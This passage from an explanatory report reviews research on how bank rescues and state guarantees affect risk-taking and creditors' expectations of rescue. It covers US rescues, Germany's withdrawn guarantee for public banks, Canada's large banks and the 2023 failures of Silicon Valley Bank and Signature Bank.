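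Approved banks shifted their lending toward riskier borrowers but did not lend noticeably more than unapproved banks. Their approval rate for riskier mortgages, those with above-median loan-to-income ratios, rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to unapproved banks. They also took a larger part in loans to companies with volatile cash flows. They raised their holdings of riskier securities by 6.8 percent and cut their holdings of safer ones by 11.2 percent, again relative to unapproved banks.

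Regulators watching capital ratios would have seen an improvement at approved banks. Compared with unapproved banks, their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 percent, while their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. A simple ratio of capital to assets does not measure how risky the assets are. Regulators also used a risk-weighted ratio, but it gave every mortgage the same weight of one half, so $100 million of mortgages counted as $50 million of assets whether the borrowers were sound or overstretched. A bank with $5 million of capital behind those loans would report a ratio of 10 percent. Approved banks mostly took their extra risk within categories of assets that had the same weight, so the ratios did not reflect it.

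Moral hazard may explain the riskier lending, but the government may also have pushed banks it had funded into it, or the new capital itself may have made them more willing to take risks. Fifty-one banks won approval and then declined the money, so they had the government's endorsement without its cash or its conditions. They shifted toward riskier mortgages about as much as the banks that took the money. This is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of official approval on its own. The evidence is only suggestive, because a difference could easily go undetected among 51 banks, and some of them had declined because they already had plenty of capital.

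Approved banks later wrote off more loans, with losses rising 6.2 percent more than at unapproved banks, and investors came to regard their shares as riskier. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the banks were buying risky-looking assets that the panic had left underpriced. The findings also count against Levy Yeyati and Cordella's "value effect", which should have made the approved banks more careful.

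The comparison cannot show how approved banks would have behaved without the programme. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at unapproved ones, so some of the gap may reflect caution among banks that had just learned they would get no help. The extra risk was also not necessarily excessive. The government wanted credit to keep flowing in a recession, and some of the extra loans to stretched borrowers may have been worth making. Duchin and Sosyura measured how much risk banks took, which is easier to observe than whether the lending was wasteful.

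Other research broadly supports the finding about risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite Black and Hazelwood's survey of 57 banks, in which all but the smallest recipients of government capital moved toward riskier loans. They also cite Li, who found a 6.4 percent increase in lending at poorly capitalised recipients, which conflicts with their own result on the volume of credit. Li's sample included private banks, and Li could not observe demand for loans. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covers 1980 to 2014 and also concludes that bailouts encouraged risk-taking. When Duchin and Sosyura put the 17 largest institutions back into their sample as a check, the shift toward riskier mortgages remained.

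### Large banks' borrowing costs

Expectations of rescue have always been strongest for the largest banks, and the main evidence of how those expectations changed is the prices creditors charged. In 2009 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that the belief that a firm is too big to fail weakens market discipline and gives firms an artificial reason to grow.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, try to separate how much of a bank's borrowing discount comes from an expected rescue and how much comes from the bank's own safety. They estimate how likely the bank is to become insolvent, using a model of its value fitted to financial statements and to the prices of its debt, shares and share options. If creditors charge much less than that risk would justify, they probably expect someone else to absorb most of the loss. The study covers six of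 the largest US banks, including Citigroup and Bank of America, from 2001 to 2023.

*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. The implied chance rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and later reached as much as 20 percent. Berndt and colleagues find that over the same period, these banks' wholesale borrowing became roughly 170 percent more expensive for a given risk of insolvency.

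A modest fall in the chance of rescue can affect prices so much because creditors charge for the risk they still bear. In the worked example, the charge for the gamble is 5(1 − *q*). It doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 when *q* falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and doubles again to 1.0 when *q* reaches 0.80. The firm in the example would gamble at all three values because they are above its threshold of 0.68. Real banks have different thresholds, but a steep proportional rise in borrowing costs can still leave creditors with little influence over a bank's choices. The model's estimate of the chance of a bailout is still about 87 percent on average.

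The direction of the change is more reliable than the level. The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, a review of such estimates, finds potential weaknesses in every method researchers have used. It likewise concludes that the 2010 reforms reduced the perception that some firms are too big to fail but did not end it.

Surprisingly, creditors expected rescue less after the largest rescues in US banking history. The most likely reasons are that the government had let Lehman Brothers fail and that Congress had created a way to wind up large financial companies at their creditors' expense. Data on six banks over two decades are too limited to establish how much each mattered. Expectations might have fallen further without the rescues. The decline is also compatible with Duchin and Sosyura's results, which concern how smaller banks behaved in the first two years after officials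 accepted or refused them. At the very least, later changes in law can apparently offset some of a rescue's effect on expectations.

### Being named as systemically important

One of those changes was to identify the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. After the crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for tighter rules on these banks. Since 2011, international regulators have published an annual list of them, known as global systemically important banks. A bank on the list must hold extra capital, submit to closer supervision and plan for its own failure.

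The 1984 newspaper list named eleven banks but placed no obligations on them. A list that carries obligations has two opposing effects on the value of the banks it names. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, measured both effects by following the share prices of the 300 largest banks in 52 countries around 12 announcements. News about the rules reduced the value of the banks that would have to obey them, but news of which banks were on the list raised those banks' value and offset part of the loss.

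The Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective ...?* (2015), a summary of the study, gives another reason to think that investors read the list as a promise of rescue. Banks with more government ownership gained less from being listed, as one would expect if investors already counted on the state to rescue those banks. Banks facing higher capital requirements also gained less. But banks from countries with stronger credit ratings did not clearly gain more, although a stronger government should be better able to pay for a rescue. Moenninghoff and his co-authors suggest that investors may have been counting on help from European rescue funds.

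Moenninghoff and colleagues conclude that publishing the names removed any ambiguity about which banks had government backing. Gerald Corrigan had wanted to preserve that ambiguity after Continental. But the rules lowered the banks' share prices by more than the label raised them, so the package as a whole did not reward them for being systemically important. The lower share prices do not establish that the banks took less risk, since regulation could simply have made them less profitable.

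When the European Banking Authority named institutions that matter to a single country's economy, their share prices fell and then recovered within days, a recovery that *On Becoming an O-SII* attributes to their too-big-to-fail status. The price of insuring their debt against default rose and then fell. This evidence is less clear because a delayed reaction is harder to attribute to an announcement when other news arrives in the meantime.

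Some economists told GAO in 2010 that the government should not make such a list, because it would put other firms at a disadvantage and encourage the named ones to take risks. They preferred a regulator with authority over every financial firm. GAO noted that supervisors would have to watch the most important firms closely whether or not they published the names. Keeping the names secret would also do little when investors can guess most of them from the banks' size, though it might matter more for firms near the cutoff.

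### Weighing the added risk against the averted collapse

Officials defended the rescues by arguing that the alternative was much worse. They could point to Wachovia, which opened and met its obligations on the Monday after its troubled weekend. They could also point to a common measure of fear in the banking system, the gap between the rate at which banks lent to each other and the rate on Treasury bills, which fell by 4.43 percentage points between mid-October 2008 and the end of September 2009. But the Federal Reserve was lending heavily and Treasury was investing in banks during the same months, and GAO did not think anyone could isolate the effect of the FDIC's guarantees.

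The case for averting a collapse also depends on how the damage would have spread. Jackson and Pernoud distinguish several routes. A failed bank may leave its creditors unable to pay their own debts, dump assets and drive down prices for everyone, or make people doubt similar banks. The risk of direct losses to other banks looks weak for Citigroup. The Federal Reserve estimated that the banking organisation most exposed to it could lose about 2.6 percent of its core capital, whereas dozens of small banks had kept more than their entire capital at Continental. Officials had better reason to fear that people would doubt similar banks. Citigroup and Wachovia had both reported that they were well capitalised, so the failure of either would have discredited the same statement from others. Citigroup also had more than $500 billion in foreign deposits, which depositors could have withdrawn quickly.

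If panic was the main danger, that helps explain why the guarantees cost so little. A believable guarantee stops a run, and then nobody has to pay. The absence of payouts therefore does not show that the guarantees were unnecessary. It also does not show that they were harmless, since creditors could learn to expect rescues from the Wachovia guarantee even though the FDIC never paid anything under it.

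The argument that the rescues were necessary is strongest for the broad measures of October 2008, when banks of every kind were struggling to borrow. It is weaker for Bank of America, where officials acted because they expected pressure, and weaker still for a legacy loan plan that barely began. It also justifies protecting creditors more than protecting shareholders, whose losses are much less likely to set off a run. In 2008, officials had few ways to protect creditors without also protecting shareholders. The FDIC could take over a bank but not its holding company, and Lehman's case suggested that ordinary bankruptcy could make a panic worse.

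Duchin and Sosyura's evidence makes it likely that government support increased risk at the banks approved for it, but no one has a comparable estimate of the collapse the rescues may have prevented. A severe banking crisis would probably have done far more harm than a shift toward riskier mortgages at a few hundred mostly modest-sized banks. That comparison favours intervening in 2008, though it leaves out any larger risks that banks may take in later decades because they were rescued.

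## State guarantees for banks in Germany and Canada

The effects of American rescues on banks are hard to isolate because officials usually step in during a panic, when banks are changing their behaviour for many other reasons. Germany agreed in 2001 to withdraw a state guarantee from its public banks. It did so in a fairly calm period, and the cause was a dispute about unfair competition, not a bank failure. Economists could therefore study how banks behave when they lose protection they had counted on.

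### The guarantee behind the savings banks

Germany's savings banks belong to local governments and lend mainly to households and small firms in their own districts. The savings banks and the federal states together own the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that raise much of their money on bond markets. Until 2001, two legal duties protected both groups. *Anstaltslast* required the public owner to give its bank enough capital to stay in business, and *Gewährträgerhaftung* required the owner to pay the bank's creditors if the bank could not. Under these duties, a savings bank technically could not become insolvent.

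Private banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank, complained to the European Commission in 1999, according to the broadcaster DW. Germany and the Commission settled the matter on 17 July 2001. According to the European Commission's *EU AGREE PLAN ENDING STATE AID TO PUBLIC BANKS* (2002), owners would no longer have to fund their savings banks or answer for their debts, and every public bank had to be capable of insolvency. Owners could still choose to put money in, subject to European state aid rules.

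The guarantee ended in stages. Debts agreed by 18 July 2001 stayed guaranteed until they matured. Debts agreed in the following four years were guaranteed only if they matured by the end of 2015, and debts agreed after 18 July 2005 had no guarantee. Between 2001 and 2005, public banks knew that their funding would become more expensive, but most of their creditors still had little to lose if a bank failed.

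### Safer borrowers, smaller loans and higher rates

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) exam(ines 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. It uses the annual accounts of 87,702 of the banks' business customers to calculate each customer's Z-score, which combines five financial ratios. A higher score means that a firm is less likely to fail. An earlier draft with the same title (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) gives the detailed estimates.

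After 2001 the average borrower's score rose by 7.7 percent, adjusted for local economic conditions. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, and its margin over the risk-free interest rate rose by 0.88 percentage points. The savings banks dropped some risky customers, but they mostly became stricter about new customers. New customers' scores improved by 0.49, compared with 0.13 for existing customers.

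Safer borrowers would normally pay less, so the higher rates suggest that savings banks had been passing on part of the guarantee's value as cheap loans. Some of the firms that lost credit may have been worth lending to. Savings banks have a legal duty to serve their communities, and the borrowers' accounts don't show which of the riskier loans were wasteful.

Gropp and his co-authors then looked for other explanations. A recession in 2002 and 2003 would normally have left the savings banks with weaker borrowers, but it might also have made every bank more cautious. They therefore compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They had no data on those banks' customers, so they used figures for the banks themselves, mainly the Z-score. It reflects how far a bank's returns would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital.

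| Measure | Savings banks, before and after | Other banks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's Z-score (log scale, higher is safer) | 3.18 to 3.68 | 4.26 to 3.62 |
| Volatility of return on assets | 0.23% to 0.16% | 0.14% to 0.29% |
| Customer deposits as a share of assets | 60.0% to 62.8% | No change |
| Yield on bonds above the risk-free rate | 0.45 to 0.51 points | 1.08 to 1.06 points |

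The savings banks started out riskier than the others and ended up about as safe, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged risk. But slightly more than half of the relative change in Z-scores came from the other banks becoming riskier. Those banks also expanded their lending after 2001. If they took on firms that the savings banks had turned away, the comparison exaggerates the effect of ending the guarantee. The evidence from borrowers' accounts avoids this problem, although it mostly compares the savings banks with their own past.

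Other checks favour the guarantee as the cause. The savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 made the largest changes, though some might have drifted back toward the average anyway. The results held when Gropp and colleagues left out 2000 and 2001, when savings banks might have rushed to make risky loans before the rules changed. Borrowers' scores had also improved between 2001 and 2003, before the savings banks' support funds announced in December 2003 that riskier members would pay higher contributions.

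The bond yields are weaker evidence because every bond in that test was issued before the agreement, so the old guarantee still covered it. Investors may have been unsure of the terms, which officials did not finalize until February 2002, or they may have worried that guarantee payments would arrive late.

### Evidence that ending the guarantee increased risk

Two other studies of the same event found that banks took more risk afterwards. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014), Fischer, Hainz and colleagues found that before July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to similar kinds of companies as other banks, at similar rates. Afterwards they lent to riskier companies, at lower rates than other banks charged. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that could expect the largest cuts to their credit ratings.

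This fits Levy Yeyati and Cordella's "value effect", since the Landesbanken lost part of their expected future profits as soon as officials announced the agreement. But they could still issue guaranteed bonds for four more years, and they issued a great many, so creditors had no reason to restrain them. Some of the money went into vehicles that bought mortgage-backed securities with short-term borrowing, and seven Landesbanken came to sponsor about 7 percent of the world market for this kind of debt. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they withdraw guarantees. They also argue that creditors still had a weaker, implicit guarantee after 2005 because the Landesbanken remained large and state-owned.

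The disagreement over the savings banks is harder to resolve. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (Körner and Schnabel, 2013) finds that savings banks' funding costs rose because the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs, and that the savings banks responded by taking more risk. Gropp and colleagues have strong evidence on who received loans, but their claim that creditors forced the change in lending is less convincing. Savings banks relied mainly on deposits, which insurance still covered, and most of their other debt kept its guarantee for years. Managers may instead have become more careful once their bank could fail.

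These results apply only loosely to a systemic-risk certification. The German guarantee covered every creditor of every public bank, in advance and without conditions, and it obliged the owner to keep the bank running. Creditors of a US bank can't be sure of a certification until after the bank has failed. The savings banks' response is therefore a better guide to the effect of near-certain protection than to that of one more rescue that might be repeated.

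### How elections helped to isolate the expectation of rescue

Germany also has a form of rescue that is closer to a certification. Savings banks, cooperative banks and commercial banks each have their own insurance funds, which can put capital into a troubled member. A troubled bank may instead be merged into a healthier one. Banks do not know in advance which would happen to them, but they can estimate the chances from how other troubled banks were treated.

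Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used these decisions to estimate how the expectation of rescue affects risk. Simply comparing rescued banks with others would be useless, because every rescued bank was already in trouble, whether through bad luck or bad behaviour. Their working paper, Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, explains how they got around this in two steps. They first estimated each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble:

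*π* = Φ(*Xα* + *Zβ*)

Here *X* stands for features of the bank and its local economy, such as its size and bad loans, and *Z* for political and regional factors that might affect a rescue but not the bank's own choices. *α* and *β* are the weights given to them, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They then estimated how likely each bank was to get into trouble in the first place:

*P*(distress) = Φ(*Xκ* + *γπ*)

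The weights *κ* measure the direct effect of the bank's own features. If *γ* is positive, banks that are more likely to be rescued get into trouble more often than otherwise similar banks, which indicates moral hazard.

Bank rescues were less likely around state elections, perhaps because voters dislike bailouts. States that had often rescued banks tended to keep doing so, and conservative state governments were more willing to support banks when they had a comfortable lead over the opposition.

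The data covered 3,517 banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8 percent were in distress, and roughly three-quarters of those received capital. In the published version, raising the expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations increased a bank's probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent, a rise of about two-fifths. That is a large change in expectations, equivalent in the working paper to an increase in the chance of rescue from about 38 to 89 percent. The working paper estimated that this change raised the probability of distress from 6.2 to 9.9 percent, so the exact size of the effect evidently depends on the details of the model.

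The method works only if politics affects a bank's risk solely through the chance of rescue. For elections, this looks reasonable. *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts* (Haselmann, Kick and Vig, 2016) found that savings banks got into trouble about equally often throughout the electoral cycle, but local politicians were 30 percent less likely to put taxpayers' money into a troubled bank in the year before an election. Dam and Koetter also used differences between regional banking associations, where the assumption is less secure. In the savings and cooperative sectors, the associations both run the funds and audit their members, so a lenient association might rescue more banks and also tolerate more risk. However, the estimate was similar before Dam and Koetter added the associations to the model.

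### Which supervisory actions helped

Dam and Koetter also tested whether the financial supervisor, BaFin, could weaken the link between expected rescue and risk. Its mildest measures were warnings, such as formal disapproval. It could also restrict a bank's business, for instance by forbidding dividends or new loans. It could intervene in a bank's management by rejecting an appointment, limiting a manager's responsibilities or installing a supervisory officer, and it could fine the bank or its managers.

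Only the actions against managers and the fines clearly reduced moral hazard. On average, actions against managers lowered the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points and fines lowered it by 0.45, although the effect of fines was not statistically significant for many banks. When Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, such as by the share of bad loans, fines still helped in most cases but actions against managers did not. They found that warnings failed, but their method could miss warnings that worked, because a bank that heeded a warning would look just like one that had never needed it.

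Of the three cases, this one is the most informative about discretionary rescue, because banks had to guess what help they would get. It suggests that a chance of rescue that banks can estimate is enough to create moral hazard, even without a promise. But German banks had hundreds of earlier decisions to learn from, while US certifications are rare. The German funds also kept many troubled banks open, so owners and managers stood to gain more from a rescue than they now would under the US exception. The German effect also came largely from cooperative banks, most of them small and owned by their depositors, so it may not hold for large banks with outside shareholders.

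### Canada's large banks

Both German studies concern rescuers with legal powers or a record of using them. The Canadian case tests whether creditors will expect a rescue when the rescuer has neither. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (Beyhaghi, D'Souza and Roberts, 2013) describes Canada as having "no history of government bailouts", although its large banks have had an implicit guarantee since the 1920s. The six largest banks held 93 percent of domestic banks' assets at the end of 2010.

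Beyhaghi and his co-authors compared these six banks with 15 smaller ones between 1990 and 2010. They divided each bank's interest payments by the amount it owed and adjusted for differences in capital, profits and liquid assets. The large banks paid about 0.8 percentage points less on deposits and 0.7 points less on subordinated debt.

The discount on deposits is probably smaller than that. Large banks have branch networks that bring in cheap household savings, while small ones rely more on brokers and the internet. Adjusting for the types of depositor reduced the gap to about 0.3 points, and a separate test that adjusted for how long deposits were committed put it at about 0.2. Wholesale deposits, which come from organisations rather than individuals, showed no clear discount. This counts against the theory, because an implicit guarantee should matter most for deposits that are more likely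 to exceed the insurance limit. However, the large banks' wholesale deposits did grow faster.

A second test is whether a bank's borrowing costs in the bond market respond to its risk. Buyers of the six banks' subordinated debt charged somewhat less when a bank had more capital. Buyers of senior debt, which ranks ahead of subordinated debt, did not respond to any of the measures of a bank's risk. The banks also raised far more money from senior debt, issuing about C$1,025 billion over the period compared with C$108 billion of ordinary subordinated debt. Investors may have been counting on government support, or they may have thought these banks so sound that the differences between them hardly mattered.

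The financial crisis seems to have strengthened the expectation of government support. Between 2004 and 2006, a bank's deposit costs varied with its liquidity and sources of funding, but between 2007 and 2009 these links largely disappeared. Canada did not rescue a bank in those years, though in October 2008 it joined other G7 governments in promising to take "all necessary steps" to stem the crisis. Beyhaghi and colleagues think depositors became more confident that the government would step in. They acknowledge that the links may instead have weakened because investors in a crisis worry about the whole system and pay less attention to individual banks.

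Canadian creditors had some precedent for expecting protection. After a large bank failed in 1923, governments backed forced mergers for weak banks, and no bank failed in the Depression even though some were deeply insolvent at market prices. A merger can protect creditors as well as a bailout does, without any public money. The evidence suggests that an implicit guarantee can arise from a bank's size and the government's treatment of weak banks, even if the government never pays for a rescue. It does not show that the guarantee made Canadian banks reckless, and none of them failed in the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

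This means that a government cannot remove the expectation of rescue just by declining to use its emergency powers. It also means that creditors may learn little from a certification about a country's dominant banks, which they already expect the government to save. They are likely to learn more about smaller banks whose rescue they had doubted.

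## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023

Before March 2023, few people thought that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) or Signature Bank was too big to fail. They were the 16th and 29th largest banks in the United States, so when officials protected all their depositors, depositors at many other mid-sized banks had reason to think that they would be rescued too. Officials let the two banks' shareholders lose their investment, which they had not done at Citigroup in 2008. The episode is therefore a fairly clean example of a certification that protects creditors but not shareholders.

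### From a share sale to a certification

SVB served technology and health care start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits. Signature, a New York bank with $110 billion in assets and $89 billion in deposits, lent mainly against commercial property and did a lot of business with cryptocurrency firms. GAO found that between 2019 and 2021 SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. Much of the new money came from companies with balances far above the $250,000 insurance limit. When the banks failed, about 88 percent of SVB's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were uninsured.

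SVB had put large sums into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose in 2022. A bank that holds such a bond to maturity gets its money back, but one that has to sell early takes the loss. Venture capital funding also shrank that year, and SVB's deposits began to fall.

*Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) reconstructs what happened next. Just after 4 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that its deposits had fallen further than forecast, it was selling $24 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and it wanted to raise capital. Within half an hour, Silvergate, a small Californian bank for cryptocurrency firms, announced that it was closing down. Silvergate had lost about half its deposits after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the press had already linked the two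 banks.

On Thursday SVB's customers asked for $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for more than $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning before it could open. The FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would not immediately receive all their money. The same day, customers withdrew $18.6 billion from Signature, a fifth of its deposits, and $25 billion from First Republic, a San Francisco bank with wealthy clients and ties to the technology industry. New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday 12 March.

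Officials took about two days to decide on the systemic risk exception. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve unanimously recommended it for both banks, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made a separate certification for each on Sunday. The FDIC moved each bank's deposits into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that continues the failed bank's business until the FDIC finds a buyer. Customers could access all their money on Monday.

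That Sunday the Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against government securities. It valued the securities at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $85. Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover any losses. The program let banks repay departing depositors without selling bonds at a loss. Unlike the certifications, it helped banks that were still open, and therefore their shareholders.

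### The six grounds

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve based their recommendations on six harms they expected if the FDIC followed the least-cost rule and uninsured depositors lost money.

| Ground | What officials feared | What they knew that weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit outflows | Uninsured depositors would run on other banks | Several banks were struggling to meet withdrawals on 10 March |
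| Liquidity pressure | Other banks would run short of cash | Many banks with mostly uninsured funding were under considerable pressure |
| Reduced credit | Fewer banks would lend, and loans would cost more | Some banks had turned to more expensive funding |
| Corporate disruption | Firms would miss payrolls and other payments | Many of the uninsured depositors were businesses |
| Lower market confidence | Investors would turn against similar banks | An index of regional bank shares had its worst week since 2009 |
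| Wider economic harm | Trouble at banks would spread to the economy | Mainly inference from the other grounds and from past crises |

Five of the six grounds depend largely on one prediction, that depositors at other banks would run. If those depositors had left their money in place, their banks would have been unlikely to run short of cash or cut their lending. The other ground, harm to businesses, would have followed directly from losses at SVB and Signature. The six grounds therefore provide less support than six independent reasons would.

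Officials had good evidence for the central prediction. Supervisors were collecting figures on withdrawals directly from banks, and Treasury learned of runs at further banks over the weekend. But Treasury staff also heard from asset managers, a venture capital trade association and banks in a similar position to SVB, all of which could expect to gain from a rescue. In a television interview on Sunday morning, transcribed by Vote Smart, Yellen said officials had been hearing from depositors, many of which might be small businesses that needed their money to pay bills.

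### What the rescue covered and what it cost

In a joint announcement, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) promised to protect every depositor in full, but not shareholders or "certain unsecured debtholders". Senior managers lost their jobs, but not necessarily what they had already earned. In June 2023 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let the FDIC recover some pay from executives responsible for a bank's failure, including profits from selling the bank's shares.

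The FDIC's estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors has changed as it has sold the banks' assets. The estimate was $19.2 billion in June 2024, and the Congressional Research Service put the cost at $16.7 billion in July 2026. The FDIC is recovering this money through a charge on other banks. It had transferred about $119 billion of deposits from SVB and $88.6 billion from Signature. The banks' uninsured shares imply that roughly $164 billion of those deposits was uninsured, so without the exception uninsured depositors would have lost about a tenth of their uninsured money on average. A company with $10 million in one of the banks might have lost around $1 million and would have waited for some of the rest.

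Within that average, companies and funds with the largest balances gained most from the protection, while a household with $50,000 gained nothing. Congress had expected these large depositors to watch their banks.

### Did depositors already expect a rescue?

Depositors who were sure of a rescue would have had no reason to run. But, as at Continental Illinois, some may have run while still thinking a rescue likely. Suppose a depositor at SVB thought a rescue was 90 percent likely and expected to lose 10 percent of the uninsured balance without one. The expected loss would be only 1 percent of that balance, but a wire transfer would avoid both that loss and the risk of being unable to pay staff the following week.

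Most older research found that uninsured depositors exerted market discipline, but Kupiec (2023) argues in *Depositor discipline and the banking panic of 2023* that they no longer do. SVB, Signature and First Republic were all seriously short of capital, if not insolvent, once their unrealised losses became widely known, and Kupiec finds it puzzling that uninsured depositors did not leave sooner.

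Kelly and Rose think markets had paid more attention than this account suggests. The banks that suffered most in 2023 had already lost deposits or seen their share prices fall steeply in 2022. In their view, the news in March was that a business built on serving venture capital and cryptocurrency firms might no longer be viable. Their evidence shows pressure on the banks, but falling deposits are an ambiguous sign of market discipline, because a start-up that withdraws cash to pay salaries may know nothing about its bank's bonds.

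Depositors may have been inattentive because they expected a rescue, but there are other good explanations, including that they did not see the danger. *Pricing Tail Risks* (Seay and Kimble 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, studies 297 listed banks. It finds that before SVB failed, share prices had done worse at banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, and at banks with little capital after counting unrealised losses. But it finds no sign that prices reflected the danger of having both problems at once, which is what makes a run so damaging. Shareholders could not expect a rescue, so they had a strong incentive to notice this danger. If they missed it, depositors could easily have missed it too.

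In *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar (2025) also find that investors' attention was uneven. They measured how closely each bank's shares moved with those of banks that had large uninsured deposits and unrealised losses. During the run, this link strengthened for only some banks, and the increase was more closely related to publications about a bank than to its finances.

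The history of bank failures gives another reason to doubt that depositors' inattention depends on expecting a rescue. *Bank Failures: The Roles of Solvency and Liquidity* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews evidence on more than 5,000 American bank failures since 1863. Even before federal deposit insurance, banks' failures could often be predicted from their accounts years ahead, which suggests that many depositors then were slow to leave weak banks.

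Some depositors may also have had a good reason to stay with a risky bank. In a model by Chang, Cheng and Hong (2023), banks that are good at taking risks attract large depositors who also want to borrow. These depositors accept a riskier bank because they value its loans. When interest rates rise, they want fewer loans and leave. This fits SVB, which lent to many of the companies that kept money there.

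There is little evidence that the prospect of a certification caused SVB's risk-taking, and better evidence that depositors monitored the bank poorly. The reasoning of Cordella and colleagues implies that protecting depositors does less damage when they were barely monitoring the bank.

Protecting all depositors could prevent the runs that push regulators to close weak banks. Kupiec argues that regulators would not have closed these banks when they did if depositors had not run. The FDIC had repeatedly identified weaknesses in Signature's cash management since 2018, but Kupiec found no sign in the three banks' annual reports of an order to raise more capital or hold more liquid assets. If depositors are confident enough to stay, a weak bank could remain open longer and lose more money.

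### What officials said about other banks

After the certifications, depositors at other banks wanted to know whether their deposits would be safe too. Officials gave several different answers in less than two weeks.

The joint statement of 12 March included a commitment to keep "depositors' savings" safe, without limiting it to the two banks. On 16 March Senator James Lankford asked Yellen whether the government now guaranteed all uninsured deposits. She replied that "a bank only gets that treatment" if officials find that failing to protect its depositors would create systemic risk (Cyprus Mail, 2023). At the same hearing Senator Mike Crapo worried about "the market expectation moving forward" (ABC News, 2023).

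Yellen's answer described the law accurately, but it implied that a large depositor was safer at a bank whose failure would frighten officials. The same day, the Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, called this a bailout for big banks that "rewards mismanagement and risky behavior" (ICBA, 2023). Five days later, Yellen told a bankers' conference that further rescues "could be warranted" if failures at smaller institutions threatened financial stability (Hussein, 2023, *Janet Yellen tries to project calm after bank failures*).

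The contradictions were clearest on 22 March. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told reporters that depositors "should assume that their deposits are safe" (Fernandez, 2023, *The Fed Hits Inflation With Ninth Rate Hike as Banks Reel*). The same afternoon, Yellen told senators that she had not considered or discussed "blanket insurance". Share prices had been heading for a modest gain but fell sharply (Axios, 2023, *Fed chief Powell says deposits "are safe"*). First Republic's shares fell 15.5 percent that day, and Lawder and Ayyub (2023), in *UPDATE 3-Yellen says not considering 'blanket insurance' for all U.S. bank deposits*, thought Yellen's comments had contributed. On 23 March she added to her prepared testimony that the emergency powers were "tools we could use again" (MNI, *Yellen Says Americans' Deposits Are Safe*).

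The fall in share prices suggests that some investors had been hoping for a general guarantee, and they would have had less reason to hope for one before 12 March. This evidence is rough because the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates on the day prices fell. Even so, one sentence from an official appears to have changed what investors thought the government would do, as Conover's testimony did in 1984.

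Yellen's statements can be reconciled as a policy of protecting depositors if a failure threatened the system, but deciding case by case and promising nothing in advance. This resembles the "constructive ambiguity" that Gerald Corrigan had recommended. But each time markets fell after Yellen stressed the policy's limits, she had a reason to stress its generosity the next day. A commentary from early 2024, republished by the Hoover Institution, stated that Treasury had signalled that no uninsured depositor at a small bank would lose money in any further collapse, which was more than Yellen had ever promised. As with the newspaper list in 1984, an informed audience took the policy to be broader than the official had described.

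### Behaviour after the certifications

First Republic's customers withdrew $25 billion on Friday 10 March and another $40 billion on Monday 13 March, when the certifications and the new lending programme were already public. They evidently did not regard the protection of depositors at two failed banks as a promise to protect them too. First Republic failed on 1 May, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with a bid that covered all its depositors, so officials did not need another certification.

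Banks also changed how they raised money. Seay and Kimble found that banks whose shares did worst in the first quarter of 2023 were more likely to sharply cut uninsured deposits and expand reciprocal deposits in the second quarter. To offer reciprocal deposits, a bank splits a large deposit into pieces of no more than $250,000 and places them with other banks in a network, which send it similar pieces in return. The customer deals with one bank but is insured for many times the usual limit.

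This is evidence against a strong form of the moral hazard claim. If depositors had expected the government to protect all uninsured money, they would have had much less reason to seek insurance for it. But Seay and Kimble did not separate what customers asked for from what banks chose to offer, and a bank might have expanded reciprocal deposits mainly to reassure its shareholders. The change also may not have restored market discipline, because a customer whose whole balance is insured has no more reason to watch the bank than one who expects a rescue. The bank's business may be as risky as before, with depositors who are less likely to run.

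Investors continued to distinguish between banks. After the new lending programme began, exposure to venture capital or cryptocurrency no longer explained differences in share prices, but shares still did worse at banks that would have used up much of their capital to meet withdrawals. For the 11 regional-bank parent companies that GAO tracked, the cost of insuring debt against default kept rising until the end of March and mostly stayed above its 2022 level for the rest of the year. Bondholders, whom the certifications had not protected, apparently did not conclude that they would be safe next time.

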